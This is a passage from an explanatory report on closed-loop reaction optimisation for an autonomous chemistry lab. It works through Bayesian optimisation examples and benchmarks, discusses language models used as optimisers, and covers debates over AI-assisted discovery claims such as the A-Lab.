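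In a closed loop, the software chooses each small batch of reactions based on all the results so far, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. The announcement reprinted by UCLA doesn't name the method the Chemistry Node will use to choose them. It is probably Bayesian optimisation, which Doyle's group has been adapting for chemists since it was at Princeton University.

### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

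The chemist first lists the options, and the software can only choose from that list. Benjamin Shields, who wrote the Princeton group's software, called making the list the step where human intuition enters, according to the university's *Doyle Lab Creates Open-Source Software To Optimize Reactions*. For their main test reaction, Shields and colleagues estimated that about 100 ligands and ten choices each of base, solvent, temperature and concentration were plausible, or a million combinations. They used earlier studies and chemical judgement to narrow the choices to four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations. They then sorted 70 available ligands into groups by computed similarity and picked 12, which left the algorithm 1,728 combinations to search, less than 0.2% of the original million.

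Next, the software turns each combination into numbers. The simplest way, one-hot encoding, gives every option its own column, with a 1 if the option is present and a 0 if it isn't. Three solvents become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This encoding treats every pair of solvents as equally different, so the software can't infer from a good result in toluene that xylene, a similar solvent, might also work well. Chemists can instead describe each molecule by computed properties, such as its size or the electric charge on a particular atom. Shields and colleagues used quantum-mechanical calculations to produce more than 1,000 such numbers for each reaction, dropped those that nearly duplicated others and scaled the rest from 0 to 1.

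Richer descriptions don't always help. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) tested computed properties on six published sets of reactions. The properties clearly improved Bayesian optimisation on one set, worsened it on two and made little difference on the other three.

The software then fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model, to the results so far. For every untested combination, the model gives a predicted yield, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Its main assumption is that similar combinations give similar yields.

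With only one result, the calculation is short. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 30% for every combination and a σ of 20 percentage points, and the first reaction gives 60%. Let r be the correlation that the model assumes between this reaction and an untested one. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Ignoring measurement error, the new predictions are

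μ = 30 + r(60 − 30) and σ = 20√(1 − r²)

For a closely related reaction with r = 0.9, the predicted yield rises to 57% and σ falls to about 9. For a distantly related one with r = 0.1, the predicted yield is 33% and σ is still almost 20. With more results, the software does the same calculation with matrices and allows for measurement error. It also estimates from the data how fast r should fall as each property changes, since a small change in temperature may matter more than a large change in the size of the base.

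An *acquisition function* turns μ and σ into a single score. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best yield so far, counting every failure to beat it as zero:

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here f* is the best yield measured so far, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted yield exceeds it. Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, which equals the model's probability that the candidate will beat f*. φ(z) is the curve's height at z.

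Suppose the best yield so far is 60% and the software has two candidates.

| Candidate | μ | σ | z | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 2 | 1 | 84% | 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 ≈ 2.2 |
| B | 55 | 15 | −0.33 | 37% | −5 × 0.369 + 15 × 0.377 ≈ 3.8 |

The software runs B first, although B's predicted yield is below the current best. A would probably beat 60%, but by only 2.6 points on average when it did, whereas B would beat it less often but by about ten points. If B gives 72%, f* rises to 72 and A's score drops almost to zero. If B gives 50%, f* stays at 60 and A is the better choice for the next run, provided B's result hasn't changed the prediction for A.

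A robot runs many vials at once, so the software has to choose several candidates before it receives any new results. The highest-scoring candidates are often nearly identical. Shields and colleagues dealt with this using a method called the Kriging believer. The software picks the top candidate, temporarily treats its predicted yield as a measured one, recalculates all the scores and picks again until the batch is full.

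When the real yields arrive, they replace the temporary ones and the cycle repeats. It ends when the budget runs out or when the expected improvement is too small to justify another round. If the model's uncertainty estimates are too low, the expected improvement will be small everywhere, even if a better option exists.

### Fifty chemists against the algorithm

Shields and colleagues, who included process chemists at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, tested the method on a reaction that uses palladium to join two ring-shaped molecules. They ran all 1,728 combinations in plates and recorded the yields, most of which were low or zero. They then built an online game that let players choose any combination and see its measured yield.

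Fifty chemists and engineers from the company and four universities played the game. They chose five reactions per round for up to 20 rounds, without books, websites or help from colleagues. The algorithm played it 50 times, starting each time from five random reactions.

Every run of the algorithm reached the highest yield, typically within 50 experiments, or 3% of the combinations. Of the 50 players, 28 came within 1% of the highest yield and 32 within 5%. The players' first five choices were better than random ones, as expected of people who knew some chemistry, but after the fifth round the algorithm was ahead on average.

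Most players stopped before round 20, often because they thought they had found the best conditions. This complicates the comparison, so the team tested two extreme assumptions. The algorithm was clearly better if the players who stopped would never have improved, but there was no significant difference if they would all have reached 100% in the next round. The first assumption is pessimistic about the players and the second is far too generous, so the algorithm probably did beat the average player, though it's unclear from the game by how much. The players also had nothing at stake, and a chemist whose own project depended on the answer might have kept going.

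The three best combinations all used the same unconventional ligand. Shields and colleagues suggest that chemists may favour ligands they know from related reactions. The algorithm did not have this bias, although people had put the ligand on the list it chose from. The team also started the algorithm with the players' opening choices instead of random ones. This helped in the first round but made little difference later, which suggests that, with a limit of 100 experiments, the method of using results matters more than the starting choices.

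The models had mixed success with new ligands. After the contest, the team tested two ligands that were not in the models' training data. For one, the best model's predictions were close to the real yields, with an R² of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). For the other, every model predicted poorly, mainly by overestimating the yields. The best conditions were still among those with the highest predictions, so a chemist could have used the ranking but not the predicted yields.

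One referee recommended rejecting the first version of the article, according to Nature's *Peer Review File* (2021). The referee objected that all the examples used palladium, that the largest set had only 3,696 combinations and that the team had measured every result beforehand. The tests therefore did not include spaces too large to screen, which the method was meant for.

The published version includes two reactions of other types, for which the team ran new experiments as the software suggested them. One was the Mitsunobu reaction, which joins an alcohol to another molecule. A common pair of reagents gave yields of 59% and 60% in duplicate runs, and the team later made a gram of the product in 79% yield with a different pair from the same list. These two reactions partly address the referee's concern, though the contest with chemists is still based on one palladium reaction.

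### Two goals at once

Chemists often have goals besides a high yield, such as a low cost or a pure product. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, which can act differently in the body. Chemists measure how well a reaction favours one form by its *enantiomeric excess* (ee), the difference between the two amounts as a percentage of the total. A product with 91% ee contains 95.5% of one form and 4.5% of the other.

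The conditions with the best yield may not have the best ee. *A Multi-Objective Active Learning Platform and Web App for Reaction Optimization* (Garrido Torres, Lau and colleagues, 2022) describes EDBO+, an extension of the Princeton software, EDBO, that handles such conflicts. EDBO+ searches for the *Pareto front*, the set of results that can't be improved on one measure without worsening the other.

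EDBO+ scores a candidate by the expected increase in the area under this front. Suppose the chemist has two results, 70% yield with 91% ee and 60% yield with 95% ee. On a chart of yield against ee, the rectangles from zero to these points together cover 70 × 91 + 60 × 4 = 6,610 units. A new result with 80% yield and 91% ee would raise this to 7,520. The software averages such gains over the range of results the Gaussian process predicts for each candidate.

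The team tried EDBO+ on a reaction from Doyle's laboratory that uses nickel and light to join two molecules. The list contained three nickel compounds, 16 ligands, two additives, three solvents, three concentrations and two light sources, which again makes 1,728 combinations. The software suggested three reactions per round. After 24 reactions it had found conditions that gave 80% yield and 91% ee. Chemists in the group had earlier changed one variable at a time and reached 70% yield and the same ee after roughly 500 experiments.

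The ratio of 500 to 24 overstates the saving. Garrido Torres and colleagues point out that the best ligand wasn't available to the chemists early in their work. The chemists had also learned from the 500 experiments which options belonged on the list. A fair comparison would give a new team of chemists the same list and 24 experiments.

For a second pair of starting materials, EDBO+ needed 15 reactions to reach 59% yield and 77% ee, up from 49% and 76%. The earlier figures came from conditions that chemists had optimised for the first pair and simply reused, so any sensible search might have beaten them.

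Chemists can use EDBO+ through a website without writing code. They can load earlier results, change the batch size, add or remove options partway through and watch the expected improvement fall. By the end of the nickel reaction search, the expected improvement had dropped to about one percentage point, which made it a reasonable time to stop. *Continuous flow synthesis of pyridinium salts accelerated by multi-objective Bayesian optimization* (2023) describes raising the upper temperature limit during an EDBO+ search, which would have been awkward with a design fixed in advance.

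In these examples, people ran the reactions and typed in the yields, so the loop wasn't closed. To close it, Scripps would have to connect such software to the robots and to the program that reads the LC-MS charts. A misread peak would then enter the model without a chemist seeing it.

### What five data points can support

Sunthetics, which leads the node's AI integration, has its own machine-learning software. Pulse 2.0's *Sunthetics Selected For $19.5 Million NSF Autonomous Laboratory Initiative* reports that the software can work with as few as five data points, but describes no test of this.

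In a 2019 PNAS article, Blanco and colleagues used AI to improve an electrosynthesis, in which an electric current drives the reaction. They varied the timing of voltage pulses. Timing is continuous, so a few measurements are much more useful for predicting the results of untested values than they would be for predicting the results of untested ligands on a list.

A quadratic curve in one variable has three coefficients, so five measurements can determine it and leave two to check the fit. A full quadratic in two variables has six, more than five measurements can determine. For the 11,520 combinations at the start of this section, an equation that included only the separate effect of each option would have 30 coefficients, and five reactions could test at most five of the ten ligands.

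Software can still fit a Gaussian process to five results, because the model relies heavily on the assumption that similar reactions behave alike. However, its predictions for reactions very different from those five stay close to the starting guess. Five random reactions also have only a 23% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations (1 − 0.95⁵).

Five results are therefore enough to start a loop. The algorithm in the Princeton contest also began with five experiments, then ran about 45 more before it found the best conditions. Data from similar reactions or a chemist's knowledge of which variables matter could make five new results more useful. But no method can establish from five results that the search is finished. Unless some of the five are repeats, it also can't distinguish a real difference of five percentage points from a measurement error of that size.

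### A closed loop for $5,000

Timothy Noël's group at the University of Amsterdam already runs closed loops on a laboratory bench. Its first system, RoboChem, published in *Science* in 2024, pumps chemicals through narrow tubing under a lamp and into an instrument that measures the product. According to ChemistryViews, RoboChem adjusts settings such as the concentration and the amount of catalyst. Reactions run one after another, so the software can use each result to choose the next experiment. The group says RoboChem can optimise the synthesis of ten to twenty molecules on its own, work that would take a PhD student several months.

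RoboChem cost over $50,000 without its measuring instrument. *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper successor, RoboChem-Flex. It uses 3D-printed and widely available parts and costs about $5,000, also without analytical instruments (Robohub, *RoboChem Flex*, 2026). The code and hardware designs are openly available (University of Amsterdam, *RoboChem Flex*, 2026).

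RoboChem-Flex uses Bayesian optimisation to choose reaction conditions, whether or not an analytical instrument is connected. With one connected, it can run day and night unattended. A group that can't spare an instrument can use a 3D-printed sampler instead, and someone carries the samples to a shared machine.

The Amsterdam group tried the system on six different kinds of problem, including reactions driven by light, an enzyme reaction that used the version with a person in the loop, and a palladium reaction for which the model started with data from earlier work. The group also carried out the proposed syntheses in the laboratory to check the results. This was a broader test than the three palladium reactions in the first version of the Princeton article.

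Closed-loop optimisation is therefore no longer new in itself. By year four, a chemist with $5,000 and access to an instrument could have had such a system for several years. The Chemistry Node will have to offer things that a small flow system can't. Vials are better for solids, which can clog narrow tubing, and a robot with a large store of ligands can compare dozens of them in one run.

### How much better than guessing?

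Random search is more effective than it sounds. If 5% of the combinations are good enough, 50 random experiments have a 92% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only 1% are good enough, the chance is about 40%. In the Princeton contest, three of the 1,728 combinations shared the top yield. Fifty random picks would have included at least one of those three only about 8% of the time, so the algorithm had an advantage over random search.

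Some published tests are easy in this way. MacKnight and colleagues included 960 combinations of a palladium reaction, many of which used up nearly all the starting material. Random sampling typically found a result close to 100%, so more sophisticated methods could hardly improve on it.

Xie, Wan and Chen (2026), in *RECOB*, compared ten methods on 14 problems from chemistry and materials science, using models they had trained on real experiments. Each method received the same ten starting results and then chose 100 more experiments, one at a time. They repeated this 20 times for each problem. They scored each method by the gap between the best result it found and the best that any method found, as a fraction of the full range from worst to best. Subtracting this score from 1 gives the share of the range the method covered.

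| Method | How it chooses | Share of the range covered | Computing time per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEBO | Bayesian optimisation for complicated search spaces | 94% | 3.5 seconds |
| BoTorch LogEI | Bayesian optimisation with a form of expected improvement | 93% | 15 seconds |
| CMA-ES | Evolution: varies the best results so far, with no model of the yield | 92% | Under a millisecond |
| Gryffin | Bayesian optimisation designed for categories such as solvents | 82% | 34 seconds |
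| Random search | Ignores earlier results | 80% | Almost none |

On a problem with yields from 0 to 100%, a 14-point gap between HEBO and random search would be a valuable improvement. But most of the gap came from simply using earlier results to choose the next reaction. CMA-ES, a much simpler method, did almost as well as the best Bayesian methods, and Gryffin barely beat random search despite its more elaborate model.

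The ranking of the top methods also changes with the test. Xie and colleagues repeated the test with the original measurements in place of trained models, matching each choice to the nearest experiment actually run. After 60 experiments, HEBO had fallen from the leading group to sixth place, while Gryffin and random search were still near the bottom. The main tests also left out random measurement error, which real plates always have. The results give a laboratory good reason to use some adaptive method, but not to insist on a particular one.

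Shields and colleagues reported a similarly small gain over another simple method, in which they ran 45 random experiments, fitted an equation to the results and used it to choose five more. On six sets of published reactions, Bayesian optimisation with the same total of 50 experiments found yields only one to three percentage points higher on average. But its worst runs were four to 13 points better than the simple method's. A chemist who will search only once may care more about avoiding a bad run than about the average.

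Many studies test only against weak baselines. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) lists many comparisons, most of which used existing data and many of which used random search as the baseline. A 2026 tutorial, *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, also compares against random search in its examples. If Scripps reports that its loop beat random choices, that would leave open how it compares with a design of experiments or an evolution strategy given the same budget.

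### Language models as optimisers

A Gaussian process starts each new reaction with no chemical information beyond the numbers that describe the molecules. A language model's first suggestions may be better because it has been trained on a great deal of chemical text. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that language models should be judged by whether this training helps them outperform purpose-built optimisers, since beating random search proves little.

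MacKnight and colleagues, from the Carnegie Mellon group that built Coscientist, made that comparison using 18 language models, random sampling and six versions of Bayesian optimisation. They gave each language model the list of options and the goal. In each round, the model received all the earlier results, described the trends it found, stated a hypothesis and proposed one more reaction. Each method ran 20 searches of 20 experiments on each of six published datasets, which contained between 648 and 5,684 measurements each.

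The strongest language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single goal. Their advantage was largest where fewer than 5% of combinations worked well. The limit of 20 experiments probably favoured them, because it gave the statistical model little data to learn from. In the Princeton contest, the chemists' knowledge also helped most in the first rounds.

Language models might also have seen the answers in their training data. MacKnight and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the models also did well on a recent dataset that they had probably not seen. The test is also less informative for working chemists because, in all six datasets, the optimiser could choose the starting materials as well as the conditions. A chemist who needs a particular molecule can't switch to an easier pair of starting materials, so a method that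 quickly finds the easy pairs would do better in this test than in the laboratory.

Bayesian optimisation did better than the language models on the sixth dataset, where the goals were to make more of the wanted product and less of an unwanted one. The data came from a less-studied reaction, with about three measurements for each set of conditions. MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the language models gave too much weight to single high readings when the repeats disagreed. Several models improved when the researchers put the article about this reaction into the prompt, but the article reports which conditions work best, so the improvement is weak evidence of skill.

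Some of the language models also proposed reactions they had already tried, which wasted part of the budget. Ordinary code can prevent this by rejecting repeats. The tests used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The two approaches are easy to combine. A language model could suggest the list of options and the first plate, and a Gaussian process could choose later reactions once there were enough results to fit. For unusual reactions with several goals, such as the node's first targets, the evidence so far favours continuing to use a statistical model.

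### Fitting the loop to a plate

A loop needs fewer experiments than a full screen, but it can take longer. Each reaction in the Princeton contest took 24 hours, so ten rounds of five would take at least ten days. All 1,728 combinations fill 18 plates. A robot that could heat four plates at once would finish them in five days. At 3.5 minutes per sample, the analysis would take about four days, much of it while later plates were still heating. The full screen would be faster but would need 35 times as many reactions.

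Choosing reactions in rounds saves more when there are many combinations to test. Testing all 11,520 combinations at four plates a day would take a month and use a lot of expensive catalyst. Five rounds of one plate each would use 480 reactions, or 4% of the total, and finish in about a week. However, larger batches mean fewer rounds, and the software has to choose the reactions on each plate before seeing any of that plate's results.

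Plates also restrict which reactions the software can put in one batch, since three temperatures need three plates. EDBO+ can work around this by fixing some variables at the values in its top suggestion and varying only the others in that round. This makes the plate practical but postpones some of the highest-scoring reactions.

Industrial chemists with similar equipment were still working on these problems last year. The programme for Unchained Labs' *Automation Open House* (2025) lists a talk by Adrian Ramirez Galilea of Takeda, a drug company that has built up its high-throughput work around Unchained's tools. According to the programme, self-driving laboratories are Takeda's "ultimate vision", and the talk was to include case studies covering the limits of Takeda's current hardware and software.

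A plate has room for a control group, an advantage over a system that runs single reactions. The node could test randomly chosen conditions in eight of every 96 vials, using about 8% of its capacity. After a few dozen searches, users would know how much better the software's choices had performed than random ones on their own reactions.

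## Finding a new reaction and improving a known one

The main task Scripps Research has set the Chemistry Node, which it calls a "discovery engine", is optimisation, or finding better conditions for known reactions. In the announcement, which UCLA reprinted, Engle also expresses a larger hope, that the node will produce methods for making a promising drug candidate or for connecting existing building blocks in a new way. NSF's terms allow both aims. Applicants had to name scientific problems that would benefit from an automated laboratory, and NSF listed synthesis, optimisation and characterisation (working out what a substance is and how it behaves) as suitable experiments.

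A chemist might call any of four results a discovery, and each needs its own test.

| Aim | Test |
|---|---|
| Better conditions for one reaction | The new conditions beat the best earlier ones when chemists run both on the same starting materials |
| Conditions that work for many starting materials | They give a higher average yield and fewer failures on starting materials that the search did not use |
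| A new transformation | Chemists establish the product's structure, find no earlier report of the same change in bonds, and see another laboratory repeat it |
| A new explanation of how a reaction works | It correctly predicts an experiment for which rival explanations predict something else |

A laboratory can succeed at finding a new reaction, improving a known one or explaining why a reaction works, and still fail at the others. Software might raise a yield from 50% to 90% without anyone learning why, while a new reaction might start with a yield of 3%. The closed loops at Princeton and Amsterdam already provide good evidence that software can improve a single reaction.

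### Linked catalytic cycles

The node's first targets are reactions whose catalytic cycles must run at compatible rates. One catalyst makes an *intermediate*, a short-lived molecule that another catalyst turns into the product. In the nickel reaction that Doyle's group optimised with EDBO+, one catalyst absorbs light and helps to make reactive fragments, which the nickel catalyst joins. If the fragments form faster than the nickel can use them, they may react with each other instead.

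An invented example shows why the rates have to match. Cycle 1 makes an intermediate, I, at rate r. Catalyst 2 turns it into product at rate kI, where I is also the intermediate's concentration and k measures how active the catalyst is. Two molecules of the intermediate can also react with each other, at rate I². The square appears because doubling the concentration gives twice as many molecules, each with twice as many partners. The concentration soon settles at the level where the intermediate forms as fast as it disappears:

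r = kI + I²

The yield is the share of the intermediate that becomes product, or kI / r. If r and k are both 1, in arbitrary units, then I² + I − 1 = 0, which gives I = 0.62 and a yield of 62%.

| r | k | I | Yield | Product per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 62% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.56 | 39% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.24 | 94% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 83% | 3.31 |

Suppose a chemist changes one variable at a time and looks only at the yield. Speeding up cycle 1 cuts the yield from 62% to 39%, so the chemist sets r back to 1. A more active second catalyst then raises the yield to 94%, and the chemist stops there. With both changes, the reaction would have made 3.5 times as much product per hour at a yield of 83%. The chemist never saw this result because they tested the faster first cycle only with the slow second catalyst.

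Adding up the separate effects is also misleading. From the starting point, raising r alone adds 0.94 to the hourly output, and raising k alone adds 0.33. Adding both gains to the starting output gives 1.89, but the actual output after both changes is 3.31.

The algebra gives a precise meaning to Scripps's image of gears turning at well-matched rates. If Y is the yield, then

(1 − Y) / Y² = r / k²

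The yield therefore depends only on the ratio of r to k². A chemist who doubles k can quadruple r without losing any yield.

Closed-loop software would also choose the slow reaction if it optimized only for yield. Measuring every vial after a fixed time would partly correct for this, because a slow reaction would leave starting material unused. Scoring yield and speed separately, as EDBO+ can, is safer.

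### Conditions that work for many starting materials

A drug company may want to make hundreds of related molecules with one type of reaction. It can't optimise the reaction for each molecule, so conditions that give a 50% yield with nearly every pair of starting materials may be more useful than conditions that give 95% with one pair and fail with the rest. But finding such conditions takes a much larger search. With 100 pairs, the 1,728 combinations in the Princeton contest would become 172,800 reactions.

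In 2022, a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign used a closed loop to search for reaction conditions that work across many pairs of molecules. Touchstone (2022), in *Using machine learning to help generalize automated chemistry*, reports that the team doubled the average yield of a difficult reaction that links carbon atoms in medicinally important molecules. Angello and colleagues, who published the work in *Science*, compared their conditions with a widely used set that chemists had developed by traditional methods. Their software chose the experiments that would most reduce its model's uncertainty. This suits the aim better than seeking the highest yield, because a high yield with one pair is weak evidence about the others.

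Doyle's group developed a different method, which Wang and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They treated the search as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a limited number of coins has to divide them between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In the chemical version, each machine is a set of reaction conditions and each coin is one reaction, with starting materials that vary from one reaction to the next. The aim is to find the conditions that give the best average result.

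One standard rule for bandit problems gives each set of conditions the score

average yield + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of reactions run so far and n is the number run under those conditions. Suppose conditions A have averaged 55% over ten reactions and conditions B have averaged 50% over two. Then N is 12, and the scores are 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.25 for A and 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08 for B. The software tests B next, because two reactions are too few to rule it out.

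On existing datasets, Wang and colleagues' method identified the most general conditions up to 31% more accurately than baselines that imitated current practice. The group then tried it on three reactions in the laboratory. Each time, it found the most general conditions after testing less than 15% of the possibilities that experts had listed. Chemists had not studied those conditions much for that reaction. Doyle leads the node's experimental design, so the node may well use this method. The method's success will depend on which starting materials the team includes. Conditions that work best with small, simple molecules may fail with the large, fragile ones that drug chemists often need.

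Souza (2025), in *Applying active learning toward building a generalizable model*, describes work from Doyle's group on another nickel reaction driven by light, for which the literature contained relatively little data. The group kept one set of conditions and varied the starting materials, so that a model could learn which ones suit the reaction. Such a model could help users of the node identify planned reactions that will probably fail, but it doesn't improve the conditions.

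OpenAI and Molecule.one also looked for general conditions. GPT-5.4 suggested adding mild oxidants such as TEMPO to a reaction that joins sulfonamides to boronic acids. Under the best conditions, yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides. The share of reactions with yields above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%, so a chemist who tried a new pair would still usually get a yield of 30% or less.

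The source of the idea is more interesting than the size of the gain. Here the language model suggested what to put on the list of options, whereas Bayesian optimisation can choose only from a chemist's list. Jastrzębski, who co-founded Molecule.one, emphasises in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the objective was highly open-ended. People had asked the system to improve one of several important types of reaction, and the model picked the sulfonamides as a difficult and valuable case.

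### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute about autonomous discovery concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley. In *Nature* in 2023, its team reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 targeted new inorganic materials in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays. Software compared the scattering pattern with the one expected for the target and proposed another recipe if too little of the target had formed.

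In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The calculations used to predict the materials had given each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. Such a disordered crystal can have the same composition as the predicted one and a very similar X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues also found that the automated analysis of these patterns was not yet reliable.

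Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab project, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better and that the work was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which made many of the compounds they attempted, but a weak defence of the claim that the materials were new.

Sizov (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, links to the same *Nature* article but gives the result as 36 of 57 targets, which suggests that the team later corrected its figures. The success rate would fall from 71% to 63%, a minor issue compared with the disagreement over novelty.

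The Chemistry Node could make a similar mistake if it identified products by mass alone. To claim a new reaction, the team would need a method such as nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives evidence of how the atoms are connected. It would also need a chemist who knows the earlier literature.

### New products from old reactions

Bartosz Grzybowski's group in South Korea has stronger evidence for automated discovery. The group asked whether familiar reactions would keep giving the same main product if the concentrations and temperature varied widely. Testing ten concentrations of each of two ingredients at ten temperatures takes 1,000 experiments, more than most chemists would be willing to do by hand. According to UNIST, the group's university, its robots could set up and analyse up to 1,000 reactions a day. They saved time by estimating the amounts of the products from how each mixture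 absorbed light, and relied much less on slower methods such as chromatography.

The results, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included previously unknown products, even from reactions that chemists had studied for more than a century. In several cases the new products more than doubled the number known, with as many as 15 substances from one reaction. By changing the conditions, the group could also get different main products from the same ingredients.

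Two later studies looked at individual reactions. *Robot-Assisted Reconstruction and Control of the Pechmann Reaction Network* (2025) covers a classic way of making coumarins, a family of ring-shaped molecules. A scan over four variables found 15 products, 11 of them new, and some formed by unusual routes. *Chemical Robots Find Hidden Reactivity in a Century-Old Reaction* (Nandi, 2026) describes a similar search of the Biginelli reaction, which dates from 1891 and normally joins three ingredients. Under some conditions, seven molecules, including several copies of the same ingredient, combined into a product with several rings.

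In this work, people chose the question and the reactions to search. The robots scanned the conditions systematically, so the group didn't need software to choose each experiment from earlier results. Measurements revealed the unexpected products, and algorithms helped the chemists work out how they had formed. The search was automated but not autonomous. Still, the case that it found new transformations is stronger than the case that the A-Lab found new materials.

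### A reaction that an AI proposed

In October 2026, Molecule.one and Google let an AI system make more of the choices. They connected Gemini 4 to Maria and asked for ideas for new chemistry. Sizov reports that people suggested looking at promising new reagents and asked for a "one-pot" method, in which all the steps happen in a single vessel. Within three days the system produced an idea and a detailed plan. It proposed joining two common building blocks through a nitrogen atom, then removing the nitrogen so that the carbon atoms on either side would bond to each other.

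The first attempt mostly failed. Maria planned 384 reactions in half an hour, chemists adjusted the plans, and the robots ran them two days later. The system took another six days to analyse the results, which showed some promising intermediates that still contained the nitrogen. Chemists tested the products and found that two ingredients in nearly all the reactions were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had identified beforehand. One reaction that didn't contain both ingredients did work.

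The chemists then ran a few experiments themselves and told the system to replace that ingredient. In the next round, 37 of 96 reactions succeeded, and one of the last runs succeeded six times out of seven. The AI proposed the specific reaction within limits that people set, and people worked out why it had failed. The chemists also reported that the AI hallucinated when it interpreted some of the papers it cited.

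How new the reaction is depends on whether combining known steps counts as a new transformation. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes it as a new one-pot process that starts from amines and aldehydes and combines reductive amination with nitrogen deletion. Reductive amination, which first failed at Iktos, is a standard reaction, and chemists had published a way to delete nitrogen from such amines in 2021. The new part is doing both in one vessel, which could save a chemist time and materials. This is useful, but less surprising than the seven-molecule product from South Korea.

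*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the products are missing from two large catalogues of drug-like molecules. This is good evidence that the process can make unusual molecules, but weaker evidence that the reaction is new, because a known reaction can also make uncatalogued molecules from sufficiently unusual starting materials.

### Choosing what to reward

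One argument against calling a closed loop a discovery engine is that software that maximises a preset score can find only what its programmers set it to look for. Suppose the score is the yield of product P, and a vial contains 5% P, 15% unused starting material and 80% of an unknown compound. The vial scores 5. The software then predicts low scores for similar conditions and avoids them, although a chemist would want to identify the unknown compound.

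The argument holds for that score, but a chemist can choose a different one. If the software scores each vial by the share of its contents that nobody can account for, the same vial scores 80 and the software tests more vials like it. The chemist also sets this score in advance, but doesn't need to know what the unknown compound will be. A loop can search for unexpected compounds this way, though someone still has to identify them.

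In *Autonomous Mobile Robots for Exploratory Synthetic Chemistry*, Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024) used software that applied rules to two independent kinds of measurement, rather than relying on a single score. It chose which successful reactions to take further and repeated promising results to check them. They designed it for chemistry that can give several products, including molecules that assemble themselves into larger structures. However, chemists wrote the rules, so the software could still miss a result they hadn't anticipated.

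Searching for unexpected results also creates work for chemists, because an unexplained peak may come from a contaminant, a decomposed ingredient or a dirty needle. If 2% of 1,000 daily reactions contained such a peak, chemists would have 20 samples a day to identify. Andrew Feig, senior programme director at RCSA, a foundation that funds science, warned of a similar mismatch if calculations produce 10,000 predictions a day and a laboratory can make only 100 (RCSA, 2026). The Chemistry Node is more likely to run short of people who can identify unknown compounds.

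The node could look for unexpected products without running extra reactions. Its software could choose reactions by yield and still save every unexplained peak, ranking them by size for a chemist to review later. Engle's group would be well placed to follow up the largest peaks during the first two years, when the node will mostly run the team's own chemistry.

### Explaining how a reaction works

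Improving a reaction and explaining it often require different experiments. In the example with linked cycles, the yield was 62% because molecules of the intermediate reacted in pairs. If each molecule instead decomposed on its own, at rate 0.62I, the yield with k = 1 would be 1 / (1 + 0.62), which is also 62%. A single yield measurement therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

Speeding up cycle 1 fourfold can show whether the molecules react in pairs or decompose alone. The yield should fall to 39% if they react in pairs and stay at 62% if they decompose alone. Neither explanation predicts a better yield, so software that selects experiments only for high yields has no basis for choosing this one. A chemist who wants to know which explanation is right has to request the experiment or give the software a score that rewards telling the two apart.

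Grzybowski's group has the best evidence that an automated laboratory can help explain reactions. The group measured which conditions led to which products and used algorithms to reconstruct the underlying network of reactions. The chemists then used the network to steer the same ingredients towards different main products. This is more convincing than fitting a network to old data, because with a wrong network they would probably have failed to get some of the products they wanted.

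Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery more interpretable* (2026) describes an automated platform that deposits catalysts using an electric current. It tested about 1,200 recipes over roughly 3,000 hours, varying 12 settings. The model that guided it searched for active catalysts and also identified relationships worth investigating as possible explanations. These are hypotheses that chemists still have to test.

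OpenAI's reaction is at a similar stage. Chemists can use TEMPO to improve yields, but they don't yet fully understand why it helps, and the company lists the mechanism among the questions that need more work.

Software that chooses experiments to distinguish between rival mechanisms is at an early stage. In 2026, RCSA and its partners awarded two researchers $60,000 each for a project to do this for electrically driven reactions at the surface of solid catalysts. Scripps already has equipment that could run a simple version of such an experiment with dissolved catalysts. The OSR could test four amounts of the first catalyst in duplicate across its eight chambers and sample each reaction as it progressed, which would show whether a faster first cycle wasted more of the intermediate.

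## Reproducible and transferable data

Other chemists can do little with a better yield or a new explanation that holds only on one robot in La Jolla. In the announcement that UCLA reprinted, Orzolek hopes the node's data will improve chemists' understanding of "reproducible and transferable chemistry". That phrase covers four things: repeating a result on the same robot, reproducing it in another laboratory, maintaining it when the reaction moves from a vial to a flask, and using it to predict how other molecules will react.

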